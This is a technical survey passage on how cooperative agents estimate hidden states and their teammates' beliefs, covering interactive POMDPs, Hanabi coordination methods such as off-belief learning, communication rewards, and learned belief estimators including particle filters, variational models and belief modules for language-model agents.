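A rational teammate's actions depend on its beliefs, including its beliefs about the observer. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, first published in 2005, build this into a framework called the interactive POMDP. It takes the point of view of one agent, i, which plans for itself and may have different goals from the other agent, j. The hidden state becomes a pair (s, mⱼ), where s is the physical state and mⱼ is a model of j. This model can be as crude as "j picks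 its actions at random", or it can give j a belief and a reward function and assume that j acts optimally on them.

If j models i in the same way, then i needs a belief about j's belief about i's belief, and so on forever. In general, an agent can only approximate the update of such an infinitely nested belief. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore cut the nesting off at a finite level:

- A level-0 agent has a belief about the physical state only, and treats the other agent's actions as noise in the environment.
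- A level-1 agent has a belief about the physical state and the other agent's level-0 model.
- A level-2 agent has a belief about the physical state and the other agent's model at level 1 or below, and so on upwards.

They work through a level-1 update in a two-agent tiger game. Unlike in Dec-Tiger, each agent has its own reward, and each can hear, with 90% accuracy, whether the other has made a door creak. Agent i initially knows that j has no idea where the tiger is. It solves j's decision problem, finds that j will listen, and predicts that j's belief in "left" will become either 0.85 or 0.15. Agent i then hears a growl from the left and no creak. Its own belief in "left" rises to 0.85, and it now assigns a probability of 0.745 to j's belief also being 0.85.

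A creak would suggest that j has opened a door, so the tiger has probably moved and earlier growls no longer indicate where it is. It would also suggest that j will listen for the next two steps, so i could safely rely on two new growls that agree, even if they contradict i's earlier belief.

Modelling agent j helps agent i predict j's actions. In one three-step example, a level-0 agent always assumes that j listens 80% of the time and otherwise opens one of the two doors at random. A level-1 agent models j instead. With two steps to go, after hearing a growl from the left and no creak, it puts the probability that j will listen at 0.966. The level-1 agent's expected return is higher than the level-0 agent's in the two-step and three-step games, and the same in the one-step game.

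If an agent considers M models at every level, solving its problem at level l requires solving on the order of M^l POMDPs. With ten models, that is about 10 POMDPs at level 1 and 1,000 at level 3, and each may itself be hard to solve.

The cutoff also makes agents underestimate their partners. An agent at level l assumes that its partner is at level l − 1 or below, so two level-1 agents will underestimate each other. Adding a level to both doesn't help. The mistake would disappear only if an agent's model of its partner contained the partner's complete model of the agent. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi note that this self-reference leads to an impossibility result much like Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

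### Hanabi and the public belief

Teammates that know each other's policies can avoid the regress by using one shared belief. *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2018) applies this approach to Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own.

The deck has 50 cards in five colours, with ranks from 1 to 5. The team must play each colour in ascending order and scores a point for every card it plays correctly, up to 25. In a two-player game, each player holds five cards. On its turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or spend one of eight hint tokens to point out all the cards of one colour or one rank in its partner's hand. Discarding a card recovers a token. The game ends at the third mistake.

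A hint has a literal meaning, such as "these two cards are red". The fact that a player chose this hint over all its other options can reveal more. The Bayesian Action Decoder extracts the extra information as follows:

1. All players keep the same public belief about everyone's cards, which is the coordinator's belief of Nayyar and colleagues applied to Hanabi.
2. A neural network uses this belief to choose a prescription g, with an action for each hand that the acting player might see. A shared random seed gives all the players the same one.
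3. The acting player looks at its partner's hand x and takes the action g(x).
4. Everyone sees this action, a, and rules out all hands for which the prescription would have given a different one.

The last step is Bayes' rule with a policy whose probabilities are all 0 or 1. It depends on what the player would have done if its partner had held a different hand, so the players must know the whole prescription.

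A two-player game starts with about 6.2 × 10¹³ possible pairs of hands, far too many for exact updates. Foerster and colleagues therefore store a separate distribution for each card, as if the cards were nearly independent, and estimate each update from a sample of hands. They sampled 3,000 hands per update in training and 20,000 in the final test.

The method averaged 24.17 points with two players and got a perfect score in almost 60% of games. The best hand-written program at the time averaged 23.37. These figures use a lenient rule that lets the team keep its points after a third mistake. Under the strict rule, which scores such games as zero, the method averaged 23.92. Explicit inference from actions accounts for only part of the success, since a recurrent network with a belief based only on hints and card counts reached 23.92 under the lenient rule. Scores have since risen, and *Ad-Hoc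 Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of 24.61 for a method from 2019.

The players had developed conventions, agreed signals that go beyond the literal content of a hint. After a hint of "red" or "yellow", the partner next played its newest card more than 80% of the time. Foerster and colleagues estimate that about 40% of the players' information about their hands came from conventions, and the rest from hints taken literally and from counting cards. The players also attempted cards that they couldn't legally play, using up one of the team's permitted mistakes to send a signal.

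### Partners that did not train together

Two Hanabi agents trained by self-play, in which agents train only with copies of themselves, can learn to treat the hint "red" as meaning "play your newest card". The rules don't give the hint that meaning, so another pair might settle on a different code. Researchers test for this with cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) reports that agents using SAD, a simplified successor to the Bayesian Action Decoder, averaged 23.97 points with copies of themselves and 2.52 in cross-play. Each agent still applied a sensible inference rule, but the rule assumed a policy that its new partner wasn't following.

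Some games have only one good code for revealing private information through actions. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of Tiny Hanabi, a small game that Foerster and colleagues also used. The first player must take a different action for each of its two possible cards, and the lopsided payoffs make one assignment of actions to cards the best. If the payoffs are symmetrical, two opposite codes are equally good, and separately trained partners can adopt different ones.

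Off-belief learning removes such codes by using two different policies in each agent's reasoning. The agent interprets its partner's past actions as if they had come from a fixed policy π₀, but it expects everyone to follow the new policy, π₁, from now on. The value of agent i's history τᵢ is then

V(τᵢ) = E[ V^π₁(τ) ], with τ drawn from P(τ | τᵢ, π₀)

where τ is a full history of the game, including what agent i couldn't see. Usually π₀ chooses actions uniformly at random. It gives every action the same probability whatever the partner knows, as in the "ignores the sound" row of the table above, so the agent learns nothing from the partner's choice. It still learns from the consequences. A card that a partner has pointed out as green is green, even if the partner chose the hint at random. Hu and colleagues call a policy that relies only on such facts grounded.

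They illustrate this with a game in which Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess. The team gets a reward of 10 for a correct guess, -10 for a wrong one, and 0.5 if Bob declines to guess. Alice can turn on a light without penalty or leave it off. She can also remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, for a penalty of 5, or end the game for a reward of 1.

Self-play agents learn to use the light as a code and earn 10. But some learn that "on" means cat and others that it means dog, so in cross-play about half the pairs earn −10. Under off-belief learning, Bob treats the light as random and still considers cat and dog equally likely. Guessing would earn 0 on average and declining earns 0.5, so he declines. Alice therefore expects 0.5 from using the light, 1 from ending the game and 10 − 5 = 5 from removing the barrier. She removes the barrier, and every pair earns 5.

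Alice's choice depends on her expecting sensible behaviour in the future. For comparison, Hu and colleagues consider an agent that assumes its partner always acts randomly, as in some theories of nested reasoning. That version of Alice has no reason to give up reward to let Bob see the pet, because she expects him to guess at random even if he sees it, so she ends the game for a reward of 1.

The procedure has exactly one solution for a given π₀, provided the policy includes a little randomness, so separate training runs should arrive at the same policy. The proof assumes that players take turns. If two agents choose simultaneously between two equally good joint actions, as at the charging bays, they can still pick different ones. A designer can fix this by imposing an artificial order on the agents' choices, but the order may affect the resulting policy.

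In Hanabi, a second network predicts what the player might be holding, on the assumption that all past actions came from π₀. Training samples a hand from this network, simulates the partner's response from there, and learns the value of the player's action from the simulated outcome. The result can then serve as π₀ for another round. A level-2 agent interprets actions as if a level-1 agent had taken them, which brings back some inference from actions in a predictable way. Hu and colleagues report these averages for two players:

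| Method | With itself | With a separate training run | With a bot that imitates human games |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Other-Play is a training method that stops agents from building codes on interchangeable labels such as card colours. The SAD agents had a different network design, so small differences from the other rows mean little, but the design difference can't explain a drop from 24 to 2.5. Playing without conventions lowers a level-1 agent's score with its own copy by about three points, but makes it play far better with unfamiliar partners.

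### Hanabi tests in 2025 and 2026

Researchers can't easily run thousands of games with people, so Dizdarević and colleagues built human-like bots to serve as standard partners. They trained the bots to imitate players in 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from an online Hanabi community, then improved them through self-play, with a penalty for drifting from the human style. The bots run on a controlled server so that other researchers can't train against them. All the games follow the H-group conventions, a set of techniques that this community's players learn and combine. The bots therefore represent experienced players who share a code, and may be a poor guide to how beginners play.

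In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) tested several methods with these bots and with Will-Hanabi, a community-written program that follows the basic level of the H-group conventions. They also had language models write Hanabi policies as code. Each model had two hours to improve its code, using only games between copies of its policy. The finished code then played without help from the model.

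| Method | With itself | With a separate run | With human-like bots | With Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| IPPO with extra randomness in training | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Code by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Code by Claude Fable 5.1, given the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
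| Network guided by GPT-6 Astra's code, given the conventions | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

The second row shows that cross-play between training runs is a weak test on its own. Those agents score 24.43 with each other but only 11.64 with the human-like bots, so they have all learned the same policy, which doesn't suit human-style partners. Off-belief learning does much better with the human-like bots but fails with Will-Hanabi. A partner that follows conventions puts information into its hints that a nearly grounded player misses, and it interprets that player's replies using conventions the player doesn't follow.

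A written description of the conventions largely solves this problem, since it specifies which π to use. Claude Fable 5.1's code comes close to the 21.05 that Will-Hanabi scores with itself. The code does worse in self-play than the trained networks do, and Chirra and colleagues suspect that belief updates that depend on a long history are hard to write by hand. Their hybrid method, in the last row, trains a recurrent network by self-play while rewarding it for matching the code's actions. This method scores best with both kinds of unfamiliar partner.

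The models also had some prior knowledge of the conventions, earning 83% to 89% of the available points when asked to recall them. This probably helps explain why Claude Fable 5.1's code scored 14.87 with Will-Hanabi without instructions. All the partners in these tests were programs, and Chirra and colleagues caution against treating the scores as evidence of how well the agents would work with people.

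Off-belief learning has also done less well outside Hanabi. In one version of Yokai, another cooperative game with hidden cards, its level-4 agents average 4.5 when paired with themselves and 2.8 when paired with agents from other training runs, compared with 7.5 and 7.3 for GPT-6 Astra's code. The method needs a simulator that can restart from imagined states, and training one level after another takes a lot of computation.

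### Rewarding actions that inform

Teammates can learn something useful from an agent's action only if the agent chose an action that reveals it. Early in training, the agent may have little reason to choose such actions, because its partner hasn't yet learned to interpret them. *Learning to Communicate Implicitly by Actions* (Tian, Zou and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with Policy Belief Learning, which uses two networks. The belief network predicts the partner's private information from the public history, including the partner's actions. The policy network chooses an action based on the agent's own information and this prediction.

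Training alternates between the two:

1. The agents play many games with the current policy. Training has access to the hidden information, so the belief network can learn from the correct answers.
2. The belief network stays fixed while reinforcement learning improves the policy.
3. The new policy gives actions new meanings, so the agents play more games and the belief network learns again.

In the second step, the agent earns an additional reward for improving its partner's belief. Let x be the agent's true private information, and let b(x) be the probability that the partner's belief gives to it. When x is one of a set of alternatives, the communication reward is

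r_c = log b_new(x) − log b_best(x)

where b_best is the most accurate belief that the partner has held so far. Using natural logarithms, an action that raises the partner's belief in the truth from 0.5 to 0.85 earns 0.53, and a further rise to 0.97 earns 0.13. Repeating what the partner already knows earns nothing. The total reward is r_e + α r_c, where r_e is the ordinary task reward and α sets the weight on communication.

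One objection to the communication reward is that it can favor informative actions that lose the team more reward than the information is worth. In the game with the pet, suppose the penalty for removing the barrier is 12 instead of 5. Alice should end the game for 1, since removing the barrier would leave the team with 10 − 12 = −2. But removing it also tells Bob the answer, which raises his belief from 0.5 to 1 and earns log 2 ≈ 0.69 in communication reward. With α = 5, this adds about 3.5 and brings the total to 1.5, so Alice removes the barrier and the team gets 3 points less real reward than if she had ended the game.

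The best test of this objection is the bidding stage of bridge, where signalling carries a risk. Tian and colleagues let two partners bid while their opponents always pass. Each bid proposes a number of tricks and a trump suit, each must be higher than the last, and the final bid becomes the contract the pair must fulfil. A bid that describes a player's hand well can therefore commit the pair to a contract it can't make.

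The agents learned an understandable bidding code. Bridge players measure a hand's strength by counting 4 points for an ace, 3 for a king, 2 for a queen and 1 for a jack. Agents that opened with one spade had an average of 4.5 points in spades and a little over 2 in each of the other suits, and their partners estimated 4.6 points in spades.

Policy Belief Learning at first improved more slowly than the same method without the communication reward, but later overtook it. Tian and colleagues measured both by their bridge scores alone, so the eventual gain already accounts for any points lost to signalling. A version that trained its belief network only once also did worse, as expected if the policy had changed and made the learned beliefs outdated. The communication reward's weight, α, started at 5 and gradually fell during training, which limits the kind of distortion shown in Alice's example.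 The communication reward mainly helped the agents discover a code, and whether they kept using it depended increasingly on the task reward.

In their other main test, a guide knows which of three landmarks a listener should go to, but can only communicate by moving. With the communication reward, the guide learns to go to the right landmark and the listener follows. Without it, the listener heads for a point in the middle of all three. This test doesn't address the objection, because the team's reward depends only on the listener's position and the guide can signal without reducing it.

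Miura and Zilberstein build the trade-off into the objective. Their agent maximises λR_d + (1 − λ)R_b, where R_d is the task reward and R_b depends on what an observer believes. With λ below 1, the agent may permanently give up task reward to be understood, which can be the right choice for a self-driving car that needs to show an oncoming driver that it will yield. In a team with a shared reward, useful information already makes up for the reward lost in conveying it, because teammates use it to earn more. Players trained with the Bayesian Action Decoder had no communication reward but still learned to sacrifice one of their permitted mistakes when the signal was worth it.

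## Estimating the hidden state with learned models

Practical algorithms seldom use the exact belief because a learner doesn't know the environment's transition and observation probabilities, and because the calculation is usually too large (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022, *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*). In a team, a learner would also need to know its teammates' policies.

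Agents use approximations instead, most of them learned from data. Four kinds are common:

| Estimator | What goes in | What comes out | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | The agent's history | A list of numbers with no fixed meaning | Reward |
| State predictor | The agent's history | One estimated state | True states recorded in training |
| Variational model | The agent's history and some random numbers | As many possible states as the agent wants to draw | True states recorded in training |
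| Particle filter | The agent's history and a model of the environment | A weighted set of possible states | Nothing, if the model is already known |

### Four kinds of estimator

A recurrent network trained on reward alone isn't explicitly trained to estimate the state. But to predict returns well, its memory has to hold whatever part of the belief affects them. Lambrechts and colleagues tested whether the memory holds this information, using tasks in which they could calculate the correct belief or approximate it closely. They trained five network designs and measured the mutual information between each network's memory and the belief. Mutual information is zero if two quantities are unrelated and grows as one becomes easier to predict from the other.

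During training, the mutual information rose for the parts of the state that mattered to good decisions and fell for the rest. Networks with higher mutual information also earned higher returns. This is good evidence that training on reward can produce something like a belief, at least in a single agent. However, mutual information is high whenever the information is present in any form, so a designer may not be able to read a probability off the network's memory.

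Reward is also a weak signal if it comes rarely. A state predictor has a training target at every step, because the designer records the true state during training and has the network predict it from the agent's history. If training minimises squared error, the best prediction is the average of the possible states, weighted by their probabilities. In Dec-Tiger, with "left" coded as 1 and "right" as 0, the average after two sounds from the left is 0.97. This is the probability that the tiger is on the left, so it gives the whole belief. But if a robot's teammate is equally likely to be in either of two parallel corridors, the average position is inside the wall between them, where the teammate cannot be.

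*GlobeDiff* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model that predicts a single state either blends distinct possibilities or commits to one and ignores the rest. A network with a separate output for each state would avoid this problem, but only if there are few possible states.

A variational model takes random numbers as an extra input, so the same history can lead to different outputs. GlobeDiff combines this with a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. The diffusion model starts from noise and removes a little of it at each of K steps, guided by what the agent has observed, until a complete state remains. Each run should give one plausible state, for example one with the teammate in the left corridor or one with the teammate in the right.

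The agent must still take the range of possible states into account when it acts. In GlobeDiff, the policy trains on the true state and then acts on a single sampled one, so it never learns to act under uncertainty. In Dec-Tiger, such a policy would open a door at every step, because that is the best action when the agents can see the tiger. On the first step, each agent would sample the tiger's position independently, with an equal chance of either door, and the team would get −57.5 on average, compared with −2 for listening. Yang and colleagues tested the method in StarCraft II battles, where it won more often than earlier methods of inferring the state. Stopping to gather information may matter less in those battles.

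A particle filter represents the belief as a set of possible states, called particles, each with a weight. After every action, the filter simulates a possible transition for each particle, then multiplies the particle's weight by the probability of the new observation given its new state. In Dec-Tiger, for example, an agent's filter might start with 100 equally weighted particles, 50 for each position of the tiger. If both agents listen and this agent hears the tiger on the left, the "left" particles then hold 85% of the total weight. Filters usually also replace particles of very low weight with copies of heavier ones.

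In *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability*, Gupta, Crowe and colleagues (2026) describe how an explicit particle belief lets engineers replace a sensor or a filter without retraining the policy and, after a failure, check whether the error was in the belief or the decision. But a particle filter needs a simulator of the environment and a formula for how likely each observation is. In a team, that simulator has to include the teammates, so each particle would need to hold a possible history for every teammate as well as a state.

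### Belief-I2Q, a variational model for teams

Pritz and Leung (2025), in *Belief States for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, give each agent a variational model of the state and let it learn its policy separately from its teammates. Their estimator is a conditional variational autoencoder. It treats the state s as depending on agent i's history hᵢ and on a random vector z drawn from a fixed distribution p(z):

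p(s | hᵢ) = ∫ p_θ(s | hᵢ, z) p(z) dz

The network p_θ is the decoder. For example, after one sound from the left in Dec-Tiger, it could learn to output "left" for 85% of the values of z and "right" for the rest.

The integral is hard to calculate, so training uses a second network, the encoder q_φ(z | s, hᵢ), which sees the true state and proposes values of z that would explain it. Multiplying and dividing by q_φ inside the integral, and using the fact that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, gives the evidence lower bound:

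log p_θ(s | hᵢ) ≥ E_q[ log p_θ(s | hᵢ, z) ] − KL( q_φ(z | s, hᵢ) ‖ p(z) )

The first term is high if the decoder assigns a high probability to the true state. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the encoder's distribution equals p(z) and grows as the two distributions become less alike. Subtracting it encourages the encoder to stay close to p(z). The agent won't have the encoder later and will draw z from p(z), so the decoder must have trained on similar values. One intermediate equation in the paper has the wrong sign and adds the divergence, but the final objective correctly subtracts it. The paper describes minimising that objective, although training has to maximise it or minimise its negative.

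The whole method has three stages:

1. The agents act at random for a while, and the designer records their histories together with the true states.
2. Each agent's belief model trains on these records. The encoder is then of no further use, since it needs the true state.
3. The agents learn policies by trial and error, each using only its own observations and beliefs.

In the third stage, an agent draws m samples ŝⱼ from its decoder and averages them:

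b(hᵢ) = (1/m) Σⱼ ŝⱼ

It joins this average to its current observation oᵢ to form the input gᵢ = (oᵢ, b(hᵢ)).

The learning rule extends I2Q, a form of Q-learning. In ordinary Q-learning, an agent estimates the return that follows each of its actions. When several agents do this independently, those returns keep changing as the others learn. I2Q therefore first learns the value of moving from one state to the next, whoever caused the move. A second function, fᵢ, predicts the best next state that an agent's action could lead to if its teammates did their part. The agent then evaluates its own actions on that hopeful assumption. In the version with beliefs, f predicts the next observation instead of the next state, and the agent adjusts its estimates towards

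Qᵢ(gᵢ, aᵢ) = r + γ maxₐ′ Qᵢ(gᵢ′, a′)

where r is the reward, γ is the discount factor, and gᵢ′ combines the predicted observation with the belief that would follow it. I2Q comes with a proof of convergence, but the proof assumes a deterministic environment whose state every agent can see, so it does not cover agents with beliefs.

Pritz and Leung compared Belief-I2Q on four tasks with a recurrent version of I2Q and with hysteretic Q-learning, both of which train recurrent networks on reward. Hysteretic Q-learning adjusts its value estimates less when a result is worse than expected than when it is better, because a teammate may have caused the bad result. The results for each method are averages over three training runs.

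| Task | What is hidden | Belief-I2Q against the two baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Which of three treasures has a reward; visiting an oracle reveals it for one step | Higher final return, faster learning |
| Gathering | Treasures outside every agent's view | Higher final return, slower learning |
| Escape Room | Keys and an exit in unexplored areas | Higher final return, faster learning |
| HoneyComb | Which two of six reward fields pay more; two of the ten agents know | Poor results, as for the baselines |

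Pritz and Leung suggest that the agents did well in the first three tasks because their beliefs include uncertainty. The experiments can't confirm this because the belief models, unlike the baselines, were also trained on data labelled with the true state. A baseline trained on the same labels to predict a single state would have separated the two explanations.

HoneyComb is also the only one of the four tasks in which some agents know things that others don't. In Oracle, all the agents share one observation, and in Gathering they pool what they see. The successes therefore show that the method can handle uncertainty about the state, but it did badly when agents had different information.

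### Why random training data failed in HoneyComb

In HoneyComb, ten agents start at the centre of a hexagonal field with a reward at each corner. Only two of them know which corners have larger rewards. Agents earn a bonus for reaching the same corner together, so ideally the two informed agents would lead the other eight to a corner with a larger reward. Because all the agents can see one another's positions, the uninformed ones could infer where the larger rewards are from how the informed ones move.

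That inference works only if the informed agents' movements depend on what they know, and in the random records used for pre-training they don't. A straight walk to the northern corner is as likely when that corner gives more reward as when it doesn't, so it carries no information about the reward. If every pair of corners is equally likely to be the better one, a belief model that had learned this data perfectly would predict 1/3 for each corner, even while watching an informed agent head straight for one. Off-belief learning ignores such signals on purpose, but here the model ignores them as a side effect of how the designer collected the data.

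Training a belief model on random play can distort its beliefs even if the agents can't see one another. In Dec-Tiger, for example, a model might be trained on games in which both agents choose among their three actions at random. If agent 1 listens twice and hears the tiger on the left both times, the correct probability that the tiger is there is only about 0.65, because agent 2 opens a door two times out of three, which resets the tiger's position and makes what agent 1 hears uninformative. If both agents later learn to listen for the first two steps, the correct probability rises to 0.97, but the model still gives 0.65. An agent that relied on the model would keep listening when it should open a door.

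One remedy is to keep retraining the model on the agents' current behaviour, as Tian and colleagues do in bridge. Yang and colleagues also start from a fixed dataset and update their model as new data comes in. Continued retraining requires access to the true state for longer, and it might not have been enough in HoneyComb, where the recurrent baselines learned from the informed agents' real movements throughout training and also did poorly.

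### Choosing what to predict

Predicting the whole state can waste effort on details that don't matter or that an agent can't know. *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* (Kontogiannis, Papathanasiou and colleagues, 2025) presents SMPE², a method that learns which details are worth predicting.

Each agent's encoder turns its current observation into a short vector zᵢ, and a decoder tries to reconstruct the teammates' observations from it. A filter gives every feature of those observations a weight between 0 and 1. With w for the weights, o for the teammates' real observations and ô for the reconstruction, the error is

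‖ w̃ · o − w · ô ‖²

where w̃ is a slowly updated copy of w that keeps training stable. A weight near 0 means that the agent loses almost nothing by getting that feature wrong.

Setting every weight to 0 would remove the error, so another term rewards large weights. The filter must also help predict the team's return. SMPE² is an actor–critic method, in which one network chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates the return during training. Kontogiannis and colleagues add a second critic that receives the teammates' observations only after filtering. Training to reduce this critic's errors raises the weights of features that affect the return.

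An example of the trained filters comes from a foraging game, where players have to stand next to a piece of food and pick it up together. Agent 1 can see agent 2 but not agent 3 or the food that the team should collect. Agent 1's filter for agent 2 gives a weight of only 0.05 to agent 2's horizontal position, which agent 1 can already see. It gives 0.12 to the horizontal position of the food the team should collect, which agent 2 can't see either. The filter for agent 3 keeps more of the information about that food, since agent 3 is standing close to it.

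SMPE² also gives each agent a bonus for reaching values of zᵢ that it has rarely had. To earn the bonus, an agent has to find unfamiliar observations, which give its teammates' decoders new examples to learn from.

Kontogiannis and colleagues compared SMPE² with other methods in foraging, in a simulated warehouse and in a task where agents spread out to cover landmarks, using six training runs each. SMPE² solved two foraging tasks previously listed as open challenges. On the hardest foraging tasks, a version without the exploration bonus failed completely, so those results can't be credited to better beliefs alone. The landmark task gives clearer evidence that the beliefs help, because the agents had no bonus there and still did better than the other methods with teams of three, four, five and eight. The extra networks roughly double the training time. On one foraging task, SMPE² took 73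 minutes, compared with 37 for the actor–critic method it builds on.

In BEPAL, by contrast, a designer chooses what the agents should predict. Huang, Khan and colleagues, in *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), add prediction tasks to agents that already send each other messages. Each agent has a recurrent network that combines its observations with the messages it receives. During training, a decoder uses the network's memory to predict facts such as where the prey is in a hunting game or which way each football player is moving. The training loss is

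L = L_RL + λ L_aux

where L_RL is the reinforcement learning loss, L_aux is the squared error of the predictions, and λ sets the weight on prediction. The agents don't need the decoder after training, so the prediction tasks add no computation when the agents act.

Huang and colleagues compared BEPAL with two methods that have no prediction tasks: TarMAC, in which any agent can message any other, and MAGIC, in which messages travel along a graph.

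| Task and measure | TarMAC | BEPAL, same type of messaging | MAGIC | BEPAL, same type of messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary prey, steps to catch it | 39.2 | 17.7 | 25.4 | 18.9 |
| Moving prey and obstacles, steps to catch it | 38.9 | 20.9 | 32.2 | 24.3 |
| Traffic junction, success rate | 66% | 83% | 86% | 92% |
| Busier traffic junction, success rate | 19% | 64% | 46% | 83% |
| Football, scoring rate | 31% | 86% | 20% | 63% |
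| Warehouse, reward | 0.04 | 14.1 | 12.3 | 13.3 |

BEPAL is ahead in every comparison, but some of the gaps are large because TarMAC barely worked. The hunting games on this map stop after 40 steps, so an average of 39 means the TarMAC agents nearly always ran out of time. *Efficient and Fair Decentralized Task Allocation Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles* (Qiu, 2023), an earlier report on the same line of work, gives 29.8 steps for a modified TarMAC with the same number of agents and map size, and 21.6 for BEPAL's forerunner. In the warehouse, the TarMAC agents first learned by imitating a hand-written program, and their performance collapsed when they had to continue without it. The comparisons with MAGIC are a better guide to what prediction adds.

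The order of training still matters when agents learn to predict. Qiu's agents caught moving prey in 31% of tests if they had trained on that game from the start, and in 85% if they had first practised on stationary prey.

Huang and colleagues report that lower prediction error goes with better performance. The rank correlations between error and success were −0.54 and −0.86 in the two traffic tasks and −0.94 in football. In the hunting game, each data point is one training episode. Agents usually get better at both prediction and the task during training, so the two would be correlated even if neither improvement caused the other.

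### Giving the policy a useful form of the belief

A good belief model is of little use if the policy receives the belief in a form that leaves out important information. In Belief-I2Q, each sample consists of a mean and a variance for every hidden quantity, and the agent averages both over its samples. Suppose a treasure is equally likely to be at position 0 or position 10, and half of the samples have a mean of 0 and half a mean of 10, all with a variance of 1. The averaged belief has a mean of 5 and a variance of 1, so the agent seems sure the treasure is near 5, where it can't be. The true variance is 26, because it also includes the spread between the two means.

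A milder problem appeared in Oracle. Before an agent visited the oracle, the mean of its belief was near the midpoint of the three treasures, but the large variance still indicated to the policy that the reward's location was unknown. That is enough in Oracle, where an agent that doesn't know the location should always visit the oracle, but not in tasks where the best action depends on which locations are still possible.

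Gupta and colleagues studied this problem for single agents. They kept the particle filter and the reinforcement learning algorithm fixed and changed only how the policy received the particles. They tried nine summaries of the particles, plus a policy that saw only recent observations, on eight tasks with five training runs each.

Two different beliefs can have the same mean and covariance (the spread in each direction), as in the task Hideout Ant Tag. A simulated four-legged robot has to find a target in one of two dens on opposite sides of the centre. The target is in the nearer den, 2.4 units away, with probability 0.74, and in the farther den, 6.75 units away, with probability 0.26. These distances and probabilities balance, so the mean target position is at the centre. In half of the games the arrangement is mirrored. This changes neither the mean nor the covariance, but the robot fails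 if it enters a den location that belongs to the other arrangement.

A policy that received only the mean and covariance succeeded in 29% of games, while the other policies succeeded in 70% to 75%. The higher rates are close to the 74% chance that the target is in the nearer den, so those policies may have just learned which nearer den was safe and gone there. Even that strategy requires more information than the mean and covariance provide.

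Preserving the whole belief is not always the best approach. The Set Transformer is a network that takes in a set of particles and processes each one in light of the others. Gupta and colleagues either trained it together with the policy, using only reward, or trained it beforehand and then kept it fixed. In the second case, it learned either to reconstruct the particles or to predict a fact chosen for the task.

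| Task | Reward only | Reconstructing the particles | Predicting a chosen fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd–Even: name a hidden number | 22% | 62% | 87% |
| Faint Beacon: find the smallest cluster of particles | 12% | 13% | 88% |
| Diffuse Beacon: find the most spread-out cluster | 11% | 13% | 91% |
| Lantern Ant Tag: find a target that is usually out of sight | 43% | 40% | 36% |

Reconstruction trained the network to keep the particles' positions but did little to help it compare clusters. Learning to predict the right cluster's location helped a great deal. In Lantern Ant Tag, learning to predict the target's position made the policies slightly worse. Deep Sets, a simpler network for sets, had a larger drop, from 59% to 30%. Gupta and colleagues explain that a single predicted position replaces the uncertainty the agent needs to decide where to search.

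In a team, the facts worth keeping probably include what teammates know and what they are about to do. These experiments had no teammates, so they offer no evidence on how best to encode this information.

### Belief modules for language models

A language model agent usually works from a written log of what has happened. Several recent systems add a separate store of probabilities, so far mostly for single agents. The *Belief-State Engine* calculates the exact belief from a known model of the task and shows the language model only that belief.

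In 40 games of the single-agent tiger problem, the language model GPT-4o opened the right door 95% of the time when given the exact belief. It succeeded 80% of the time when it saw only the latest sound, and also when it kept a written description of its belief. Without the exact belief, it opened a door on its first turn in every game. With it, the model listened another 1.45 times on average.

The advantage is less certain than these figures suggest. In another 25 games, the same system with the exact belief succeeded in only 84%. A version that never corrected its belief after a sound succeeded in 4%, because it mostly listened until time ran out. In a second task, attacking a computer network, the returns of the three methods were too close to distinguish.

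Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, address a problem that arises when no exact model exists. If an online service fails to respond a few times, an agent might store the conclusion that the service is broken. It then stops using the service and never finds out that the fault was temporary. Their system stores several explanations, each with its own probability p, and raises that probability when new evidence supports it:

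p′ = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ)

Here Δ is the strength of the evidence, and p′ can't go above 0.99. With p = 0.5 and Δ = 0.4, one more failure raises the probability to 0.70, and a second raises it to 0.82. Liao and colleagues report that their method had the best average results of the memory methods they compared on tests of long conversations and household tasks.

These numbers aren't strictly a belief, because the probabilities of competing explanations don't have to add up to 1. The formula also treats every observation as independent evidence, so ten failures during one short outage would count as ten separate signs that the service is permanently broken. The main benefit is that the agent keeps the other explanations in memory, so it still has a reason to try the service again.

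### Testing an estimator

A belief is calibrated if events given a probability of 0.85 happen 85% of the time. Calibration alone is a low bar, since an estimator that always gives 0.5 in Dec-Tiger is perfectly calibrated and useless. The *Belief-State Engine* paper uses two scores that also reward informative beliefs. With s* for the true state, they are

Brier score = Σₛ (b(s) − 1[s = s*])²

log loss = −log b(s*)

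where 1[s = s*] is 1 for the true state and 0 for the others. Lower is better for both. The table gives the average scores of three estimators after both agents in Dec-Tiger have listened once and one of them has heard the tiger on the left:

| Belief in "left" | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, ignoring the sound | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.85, the correct belief | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| 0.97, too confident | 0.28 | 0.55 |

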